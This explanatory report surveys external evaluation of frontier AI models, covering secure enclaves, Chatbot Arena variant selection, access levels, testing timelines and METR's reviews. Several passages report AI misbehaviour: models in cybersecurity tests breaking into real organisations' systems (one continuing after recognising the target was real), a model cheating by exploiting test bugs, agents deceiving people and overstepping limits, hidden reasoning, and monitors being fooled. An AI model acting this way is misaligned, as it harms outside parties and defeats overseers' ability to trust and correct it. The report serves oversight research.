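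*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test with real secrets on 27 August 2026. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with prompts from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The prompts covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

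Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, show that two organisations were willing to put real secrets into an enclave and that the test ran. They do not report how the model scored. They describe three gaps in the protection. Google could not replace all of its private code with open-source parts in the time available, so nobody could inspect or restrict everything that ran, and AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. Outsiders could not rebuild some of the system software to check its fingerprint. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

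Google was therefore the developer, the cloud company and the verifier. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the machine's owner, but here the owner was Google, which was not supposed to see the questions. AVERI had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. The 2024 pilot avoided this by using Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither side.

Larger models will be harder to test this way because they need many chips. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between the chips could reveal secrets about the model. The enclave slows computing by less than 5%, so most of the added work is in legal agreements and code review. An evaluator who can't see the weights also needs another way to confirm that the weights being tested belong to the model customers use.

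A creator can also license a restricted test to the developer, as Epoch does with the verifiers for its unsolved problems. Developers can get restricted biology tests too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists an evaluation based on the VCT, SecureBio's virology test. A developer that runs such a test itself can use it on models that outsiders aren't allowed to access, but the creator must trust the developer to keep the questions out of training and report the score honestly.

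### Chatbot Arena and the models nobody saw

Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of questions to protect. Visitors to its website type whatever they like, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's skill from its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. On the site's scale, a model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time.

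Visitors ask new questions every day, so a model can't memorise a fixed set of answers. However, developers can learn what kinds of questions visitors ask and which answers visitors prefer. They can also enter several versions of a model and see which one visitors like best.

A developer could keep the scores of its other variants private and publish only the one for the model it released. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how much some developers benefited from this. They combined records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected random contests from the site in early 2025, which let them identify models being tested under false names. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10. They found none from academic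 laboratories.

Access to user data was also unequal. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. This was partly because the site showed some developers' models far more often than others'. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of a day's contests, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. A developer that serves its own model sees every question the site sends to that model. If another company hosts the model, the developer can request only 20% of the data.

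To test whether Arena data was useful, the team trained versions of a model on different amounts of it and compared them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions in the style of the Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, and the version with 70% Arena data in its training mix won 49.9%. The extra data did little for other tasks, so the model had mostly learned to give answers that Arena users prefer.

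Many of the authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study because the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models too rarely. They disclose this conflict of interest.

### Why the best of ten scores too high

Choosing the best of several equally good variants inflates a leaderboard rating by luck, just as choosing between checkpoints can inflate a FrontierMath score. Suppose a developer enters ten such variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the luckiest of the ten will on average be 1.54 standard errors above its true rating:

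expected excess ≈ 1.54 × 10 ≈ 15 points

A developer that publishes only this variant will report a rating about 15 points too high. The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, but in direct proportion to the standard error:

| Equally good variants | Average excess with a standard error of 10 | Average excess with a standard error of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
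| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

A lead of 15 points means winning only about 52% of contests, but it can move a model up several places when ratings are close. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries were rated 1052 and 1069, with four models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way (a standard error of about 10). The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

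The paper's simulations produced larger effects, but it reports their size inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. The two figures can't come from the same assumptions, because more variants should never produce a smaller gain.

### The operators' reply

Arena, as the operators now call themselves, objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings, which determined the size of the gain. They estimated that a developer that tested 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in. The 11-point figure is plausible, since the calculation above gives the same result for 50 equal variants if the standard error is 5.

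The operators also said that the difference between the two identical models was within the expected statistical noise. They are right, since a gap this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that chooses its best result benefits from that noise.

Another dispute was partly about definitions. Arena complained that the paper gave open models a share of only 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models alone and 38.6% with open-weight models included, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena's objection to the training experiment is stronger. An AI model judged the answers on ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show how much a model would gain with human voters.

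Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. But it also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear.

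The programmer Simon Willison wrote that Arena had avoided the main issue in its first responses, which was that developers could test dozens of models and hide all but the best score. Arena did address this in its fuller reply, arguing that it is good to help developers find their best model. This argument has some force when the variants really differ in quality. Even then, luck will raise the winner's score, and the voters' favourite may not be the best model for other work.

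Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. Arena's planned changes included neither. Arena said it would mark models it had retired from the contests, and label a score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 votes after release. Those votes would reduce the excess, but if Arena counted them equally with 2,000 votes from before release, about half the excess would remain when Arena removed the label. The label would apply only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, so it would not apply to the ten variants in the example above.

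## Access to the model

Ranking models on a leaderboard requires only their answers. Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities often need more access, because a model can have an ability that never appears in its ordinary answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Jacob Charnock and four colleagues, sorts the methods an evaluator might use into black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and treats information about the model and time for testing separately.

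Evaluators who get no access before release have to test the public product. Query limits may leave them with too few results to support a conclusion, and by the time they find a danger, the public already has the model.

### Black-box access

An evaluator with black-box access can send prompts to the model before release and read the answers. This is enough to find many dangerous abilities and many ways around the safeguards. If the model fails at a task, however, it may still have the ability, because the evaluator may have prompted it poorly.

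Sending more prompts helps only up to a point. Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 requests for help with a dangerous task and the model never helps. If it actually helped 0.3% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no harmful answer in 1,000 attempts:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the evaluator can't confidently rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 harmful answers in a million similar requests from the public. The calculation also covers only the kinds of request the evaluator thought of. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, and black-box testing will miss it unless a tester happens to type the trigger.

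Querying a model is the least risky grade of access for developers, but a competitor can still train a copy of the model on its answers, which is called distillation. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rated the risks of each type of access for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. For querying, they rated theft as a medium risk and jailbreaking (using prompts to get past a model's safety training) as a high one. They consulted 39 experts, including staff of AI developers, and Google supported the project. They call the ratings indicative, and most of their examples of harm did not involve evaluators, so the ratings are better evidence of what experts worry about than of how often those harms occur.

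### Four options that change a black-box test

A developer can make black-box access much more useful without showing the evaluator any of the model's internals.

The first option is the raw chain of thought, which helps an evaluator distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that refuses or holds back. OpenAI gave METR the raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR (2026) observed substantial reasoning about the test environment. But the text is only useful if training has not taught the model to hide its reasons. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may stop writing them down and still act on them. METR therefore credited OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. Sharing the reasoning is risky for the developer because a competitor could use it to train a copy of the model.

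A helpful-only version shows what the model can do, but not how much help a malicious customer could get, because the version customers use refuses some requests. The two versions are also trained differently, so their abilities at other tasks may differ slightly. Helpful-only access is the most dangerous black-box option for the developer, because a dishonest evaluator, or anyone who stole the evaluator's login, could use the model to plan a real cyberattack.

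Developers can also switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. By running the same prompts with the classifiers on and off, an evaluator can see how much the classifiers catch and how much the model refuses by itself. "Without safeguards" can therefore mean that only the external safeguards are off, or that the model's own refusals have been removed too. When Anthropic tested several models' hacking skills in 2026, it switched off the classifiers and monitoring, but the models kept their safety training. Such a test can still underestimate what a model could do if someone removed its refusals.

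With earlier checkpoints, evaluators can see how an ability grew during training and prepare their tests before the final model is ready. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final checkpoint and a second version that it called "railfree".

### Grey-box access

Grey-box access lets evaluators see some of a model's internals and train it further on their own data (fine-tuning). Evaluators may also be able to change how the model selects each token (a word or part of one) and see how the classifiers scored each prompt. The internals they see may include log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each token, and some of the activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt.

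Log-probabilities save a lot of testing. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. If the evaluator asks each question once, chance alone gives the score a standard error of:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and an evaluator asks each question once, the standard error of the score is 4.6 percentage points. To reduce it to one point, the evaluator would have to ask every question 21 times. With log-probabilities, they can read the 70% directly after asking once. Log-probabilities help less with models that reason before they answer. The reasoning differs each time, and the log-probabilities apply only to the reasoning the model produced on that attempt, so the evaluator still has to sample several chains of thought.

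Evaluators who can fine-tune a model can better estimate the most it could do. If a few hundred examples are enough to make the model perform a task it had failed, it probably had most of the ability already. A failed attempt is weaker evidence of what the model can't do, because someone with more data or skill might succeed.

A developer that gives evaluators access to its model risks exposing how it built the model. Carlini and colleagues (2024), cited in *Expanding External Access*, showed that outsiders can work out details of a model's size and architecture from its log-probabilities. The data an evaluator used to remove a model's refusals would also be useful to an attacker.

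### White-box access

With white-box access, an evaluator can see and change everything inside the model. Its gradients show how a small change in any part of the model or its input would affect the output, so the evaluator can use them to search systematically for a prompt that defeats the safeguards. The evaluator can also alter the activations while the model is running, to see whether an ability appears that the model did not show before. They can fine-tune the model with their own loss function, the formula that training is designed to minimise, and so decide what the model should learn as well as which examples it sees.

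White-box methods are the best available for finding backdoors and deliberate underperformance, but the evidence for them comes from models with public weights. According to the paper, no outside evaluator was known to have tried them on a closed model as of January 2026. Researchers also have to interpret what they find. A pattern of activations that usually accompanies lying in one set of examples may mean something else in another.

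Developers most fear losing the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. But evaluators can use white-box methods without having a copy of the weights. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous type of access overall, because someone could plant a backdoor or remove a safety control. That danger is smaller if the evaluator works on a separate copy that the developer deletes afterwards.

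Evaluators cannot answer some questions even with white-box access to a finished model. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. It added that a later model that misbehaved less might only have learned to avoid detection. METR said that a traditional pre-release test could not settle this, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

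### Three access levels, and a case that fits none of them

The paper combines model access, information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and matches them to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with all four options above | Minimal, except about safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
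| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control of sampling, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Adds deployment settings and details of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Adds full access to activations, gradients and classifiers, and custom loss functions | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or when the release decision depends on the result |

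Suppose one evaluator has white-box access at a developer's office for ten business days, and another has black-box access from home for 60. The second reaches AL1 if the developer also provides the four options and the required information. The first reaches no level, because even AL1 requires 20 business days. The second therefore ranks higher, although only the first has a good chance of finding a backdoor.

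The ranking would make sense if the question were how well the model performs on long and difficult tasks. The second evaluator has time to build a good harness, read the failures and try again, while the first may spend half the visit getting their tools to work. But neither arrangement can replace the other. According to the paper, the different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutable, and developers can mix levels. A report should therefore state the model access, the information and the time separately, since a single level could hide the one that mattered.

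The boundaries between the levels have other problems. The paper lists reading activations as a grey-box method but leaves it out of AL2, so an evaluator who can read activations but not change them falls between AL2 and AL3. It also says evaluators at AL1 have too little time to design their own tests or repeat failed ones, although AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum of 20 business days.

Hurel and colleagues adopted the three levels but moved the raw chain of thought and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) from AL1 to AL2. A developer could promise "AL1 access", withhold the chain of thought and cite a published framework in its defence. Contracts should therefore list the specific access methods.

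Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can clearly provide AL2 today. There is some evidence for this, since developers have already offered fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over sampling. But they did so at different times and for different models, and the paper doesn't name an evaluator that received all of these together before a release.

### How long evaluators get

Under the EU code, 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of serious risks, but evaluators have often had much less time. The table shows what is known about several models.

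| Model | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Outside evaluators | One week |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Four weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Apollo Research | Not stated; Apollo gave no formal assessment |
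| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | Not stated |

The figures for the two Sonnet models come from *Expanding External Access*, which gives the period for Sonnet 4.5 as "less than a week" in one place and one week in another. METR reported having four weeks with GPT-5. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, this was apparently the longest documented period for a recent model. Four weeks is about 20 business days, so the longest known period only just meets what the code treats as normal.

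The cases from 2026 show no clear improvement. METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI supplied but not how long METR had it. Some commercial testing is faster still. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the company, which tests models' hacking abilities for leading developers, typically has to deliver results within 48 to 72 hours. In that time it runs thousands of simulations or more on the new model and at least one older model for comparison.

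In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to a model that behaves differently, or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. This is a particular problem with new models, which may make old tests unsuitable. Apollo expected the experiments it needed for Opus 4.6 to take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. That was more honest than reporting a reassuring result from a test that no longer worked, but it left the public without Apollo's judgment of the model.

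METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the model's cheating. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness, for example by exploiting bugs in the test. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. It did not attribute the problem to a lack of time, but the obvious remedy is to rewrite the tasks so that cheating fails and then test the model again, which nobody can do in a few days.

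Giving evaluators more time means the developer's staff have to support them for longer, and it may delay the release. The model may also change so much in 20 days that the evaluators test the wrong version. Developers can reduce this last problem by supplying an early checkpoint for preparation and keeping the final days for testing the finished model.

Some questions don't need 20 days. The METR employee who tested Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents took three weeks, or about 15 business days. METR lists a later exercise of the same length at OpenAI, which also included an employee of the nonprofit Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. However, the question was narrow, and one clear weakness is enough to show that a system is flawed. Showing that a model lacks an ability takes much longer.

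### How developers can protect their secrets

Evaluators can use many grey-box and white-box methods through an interface, without holding the weights. The evaluator sends a request, such as a prompt and the part of the model whose activations they want to see. The developer's server runs the model and returns only the requested data. The developer can also limit the number of requests and refuse types of request the evaluation doesn't need. Using an interface protects the weights from simple copying, but the answers can still leak information, as the work on log-probabilities showed, so the developer also has to monitor the pattern of requests.

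Some material is too sensitive to send outside the company. Companies in other industries let auditors read such documents in a supervised room on their premises, with an escort and no wireless connections for outside devices. AI developers could use similar rooms for internal reports or white-box tests. This would make leaks less likely, but evaluators would have to travel and might not be able to use their own software.

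RUSI's framework recommends ordinary security measures for both kinds of access. Under the principle of least privilege, each person gets only the access their task requires. The developer screens staff before they start, records what they do, and gives them logins that expire automatically when the evaluation ends. The framework makes developers responsible for all the technical controls, makes both sides jointly responsible for the contract terms and nearly all the procedures, and assigns nothing to the evaluator alone.

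The framework's recommendation that contracts require the evaluator to destroy data could also get in the way of good evaluation. If the evaluator deletes the records of a test, nobody can later check whether it scored the answers correctly. A better clause would specify how long the records must be stored securely and who may ask to see them.

Evaluators also have to keep secrets from their own colleagues. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation. When a developer gives METR an unreleased model, METR assigns it an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers on that evaluation can query the model or read its answers, and they work on a secret copy of METR's software. METR runs background checks on new staff and asks them awkward questions in practice interviews. It also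 warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a revealing meeting title on a room display, a bet in a prediction market, or telling someone that METR does not have access to a particular model. If staff always said when METR lacked access, refusing to answer would reveal that it had access.

The same policy tells staff not to make general comments about AI companies that draw on non-public information. For example, they should avoid saying that no company is close to a certain ability, except in official communications. This protects the developers, but it limits what some of the best-informed people can say publicly about unreleased models.

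### METR's two security incidents

METR's policy dates from February 2026, and attackers soon showed its limits. In August, METR (2026) published an account of two incidents. It believes neither exposed sensitive information to the attackers.

In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, outside METR's own systems. A flaw in an app the researcher had built with AI help switched off the app's login check without warning. An attacker got in and stole a key that METR used to run publicly available models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in free computing credits that the developer had given METR.

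METR took so long to notice partly because large evaluations also use a lot of credits and produce many odd errors. Getting the credits for free had created a security weakness, because METR received no bill that could have alerted it. It also had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to advanced models began probing METR's public systems. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a tool for searching a database of test results. The database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but it also held some output from sensitive ones. METR took the tool offline when it first learned of the attack, then put it back a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered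 the flaw or read any private data.

METR's internal barriers worked in March, because the researcher had no access to sensitive models and the thief could steal only credits. In May, the barriers failed when someone put sensitive data in the wrong place, and METR seems to have escaped harm partly by luck. The security firm Calif checked METR's findings on the first incident. METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a head of security and added spending alerts where it can.

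The incidents are a fair reason for developers to be cautious, especially since METR is probably better prepared than most small evaluators. But developers also rely on many other outside parties, and a developer that refused all evaluators would still face the risk of a breach at one of them. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) describes how a chain of breaches at outside suppliers helped people get into a model that Anthropic had restricted.

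### Who secures the test environment

RUSI's framework is mainly about people who steal or misuse a model. It mentions models that misbehave on their own, but sets that risk aside and includes no control to stop a model under test from reaching the outside world. A series of incidents two months after its publication showed why evaluators and developers need such a control.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking abilities. The tests used environments built by Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models mostly assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. One of the three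 models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while another reached the same conclusion and carried on.

Anthropic found the incidents only when it searched the records of 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI had reported a break-in by its own models. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Irregular later said that the underlying problem had affected several of its customers, though in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Because Irregular runs thousands of simulations for each evaluation, even failures this rare will happen eventually. METR said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of similar attacks.

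Both Anthropic and Irregular could have prevented the incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. It said it would approach the fixes as if it were solely responsible. Irregular intends to document each test's set-up and agree it with the customer. It also argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers have it, so a simple ban would not suit every evaluation.

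The contract should say who secures the test environment, what the model is allowed to reach, and who checks these limits before every run. Someone also has to watch the test as it happens, with the authority to stop it, and someone has to warn any outsiders affected. A contract can stop each side from assuming that the other has done the check, though it can't prevent technical mistakes.

These duties matter most when the developer has switched off its safeguards for the test, as Anthropic had. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. The duties are also harder to share when the evaluator wants privacy. A developer that has promised to keep no record of the queries, as OpenAI sometimes has, will have nothing to search afterwards, so the evaluator has to keep the records and do the monitoring itself.

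## Access to information about the model and its developer

An evaluator can have full access to a model and still not know how the developer trained it, what the developer's own tests showed, or how its staff use the model. Evaluators rely on the developer to tell them these facts or let them look them up.

### What a model's answers cannot settle

Training can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its chain of thought, so an evaluator who reads honest-looking reasoning also needs to know what the training rewarded.

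The developer's own test results may also contradict the evaluator's. An outside team might find no sign of a dangerous ability that the developer's staff have already got the model to show with a better harness. The team's reassuring report would then be wrong, and the team would only find out if someone told them.

Internal use is even harder to observe from outside. Developers use models to work on their own software before releasing the models to the public, and evaluators can't learn what the models did during that work from a test on practice tasks.

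Evaluators ask for five main kinds of information:

- Training data and methods. For example, OpenAI disclosed that an early version of o3 had practised on public ARC-AGI puzzles.
- Deployment settings, such as whether an AI agent inside the company can run code without a person's approval.
- Internal results, such as Anthropic's benchmark scores for models it has not released.
- Safeguards, such as which of an agent's actions the monitoring software reads.
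- Incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which METR later investigated.

### How far an evaluator can check it

The same fact can reach an evaluator in several forms. The table lists them roughly from the hardest to check to the easiest.

| Form | What the evaluator can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Very little, beyond whether it conflicts with other evidence | Companies' statements about how they trained a model's reasoning |
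| Questionnaire | Whether the answers fit together and match how the model behaves | OpenAI's answers about GPT-5 |
| Interview | Whether several employees give the same account and can answer follow-up questions | About 15 interviews with Anthropic staff |
| Document | Whether the argument holds and agrees with other documents | Anthropic's unredacted risk reports |
| Raw records | Whether the developer's summary is right, by repeating the counts | Records of OpenAI's test runs on gpt-oss |
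| The evaluator's own search | Whether the developer left something out, within the systems it has opened | A METR employee's three weeks of testing Anthropic's monitoring |

Whether a document is better evidence than an interview depends on why it was written. A memo that staff wrote for their own use months before the evaluation is good evidence, because they didn't write it to persuade an evaluator. A document written for the evaluation may be little better than answers to a questionnaire.

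METR's test of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows what the weaker forms can add. METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says this review helped establish that GPT-5 probably wasn't doing so, and also caught many cases of cheating. Because the reasoning could have been misleading, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities and the monitoring results weren't misleading.

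The checklist was a questionnaire, and the answers were in effect attestations. They were useful because they covered facts that METR could not get from the model. But even an honest company can be mistaken about how it trained its model, and METR's conclusion would be wrong too.

### METR's report on four companies

METR collected this kind of information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers 16 February to 16 March and came out on 19 May. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

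Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report that METR went on to write.

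METR organised the evidence as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains what it used for each.

To assess the agents' capabilities, METR ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. It also asked the companies how they used agents. The agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

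To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, its own tests and private reports by the companies, and considered what the companies' training methods rewarded. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

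On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor that reads the reasoning is likely to catch a plot. Existing monitors had caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied. At Anthropic, the METR employee acted as a misbehaving AI and managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the employee almost immediately if they had also read the employee's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors as the employee did.

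METR thought the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

### What METR could not verify

The reassuring part of this conclusion depends heavily on what the companies told METR. According to the information METR had about the models' design, none of the four companies' best models could reason at length without writing it down. METR could partly check this by looking at how models performed on four benchmarks without reasoning. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR considered experiments on how misleading a model's reasoning can be, but these can't show what a company did in training.

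The evidence on motive has a similar weakness, because METR learned of unpublished incidents from the companies. If a company had missed an agent's attempt to gain power, or chosen not to report it, METR would probably not have known.

METR also let any company leave the pilot silently until that company had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Because METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies, the public learned that the quality of monitoring varied, but not which company's was worst. METR acknowledges that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

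### A closer study of Anthropic

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its website lists one later exercise, dated August to October 2026. This appears to be a study of Anthropic alone, which METR published on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research.

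Anthropic gave METR nearly every form of information in the table above, according to a list quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power, counts of code changes, internal documents and staff surveys. It also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for the project. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

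METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because employees had answered with little effort and because a company does not speed up as much as each person in it does. Some work, for example, has to wait for experiments to finish.

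The benchmark scores gave a much lower figure. Anthropic had already published an estimate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. Including the scores of newer, unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes the earlier figure, so the unpublished scores did not overturn it. According to thezvi, they ruled out the possibility that one unusually good model had made a steady trend look like an acceleration.

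The deeper information had more effect on METR's view of what might slow progress. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times as it received more detail, and it was not confident in its final view. An evaluator with fewer documents might have settled on an earlier view without realising it was unreliable.

Readers can't follow most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the redacted details could help others develop AI faster and so add to the risks that worried METR.

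### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also worked with Anthropic in a way that requires less information. Anthropic writes an argument that the risk from its models is low. METR reads the unredacted version, questions the people who wrote it, and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This lets METR concentrate on the argument's weak points, but METR may miss a danger that the argument leaves out.

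The first of these arguments was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025). It concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what the public version would leave out.

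In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main concern was that the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests as tests and behaved better in them than it would elsewhere. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had not caught, and suspected there might be more.

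The review in May 2026 was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of employees who used the model. METR said the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, a mistake that would be hard to spot from a summary. And it did not consider that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

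METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. The March review had also relied partly on the model's weeks in public use without a major incident. Evidence that emerges only after release cannot help anyone decide whether to release a model.

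Anthropic planned to revise the section in response, and METR published a second review that accounted for the expected changes. METR still advised people to read the first review, which covered Anthropic's original argument. Publishing both was sensible, because readers of the second alone would not have known how weak the original evidence was.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that it covered three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the first two chapters but had very different amounts of information for each. SecureBio was reviewing the third in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

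For the chapter on misalignment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight".

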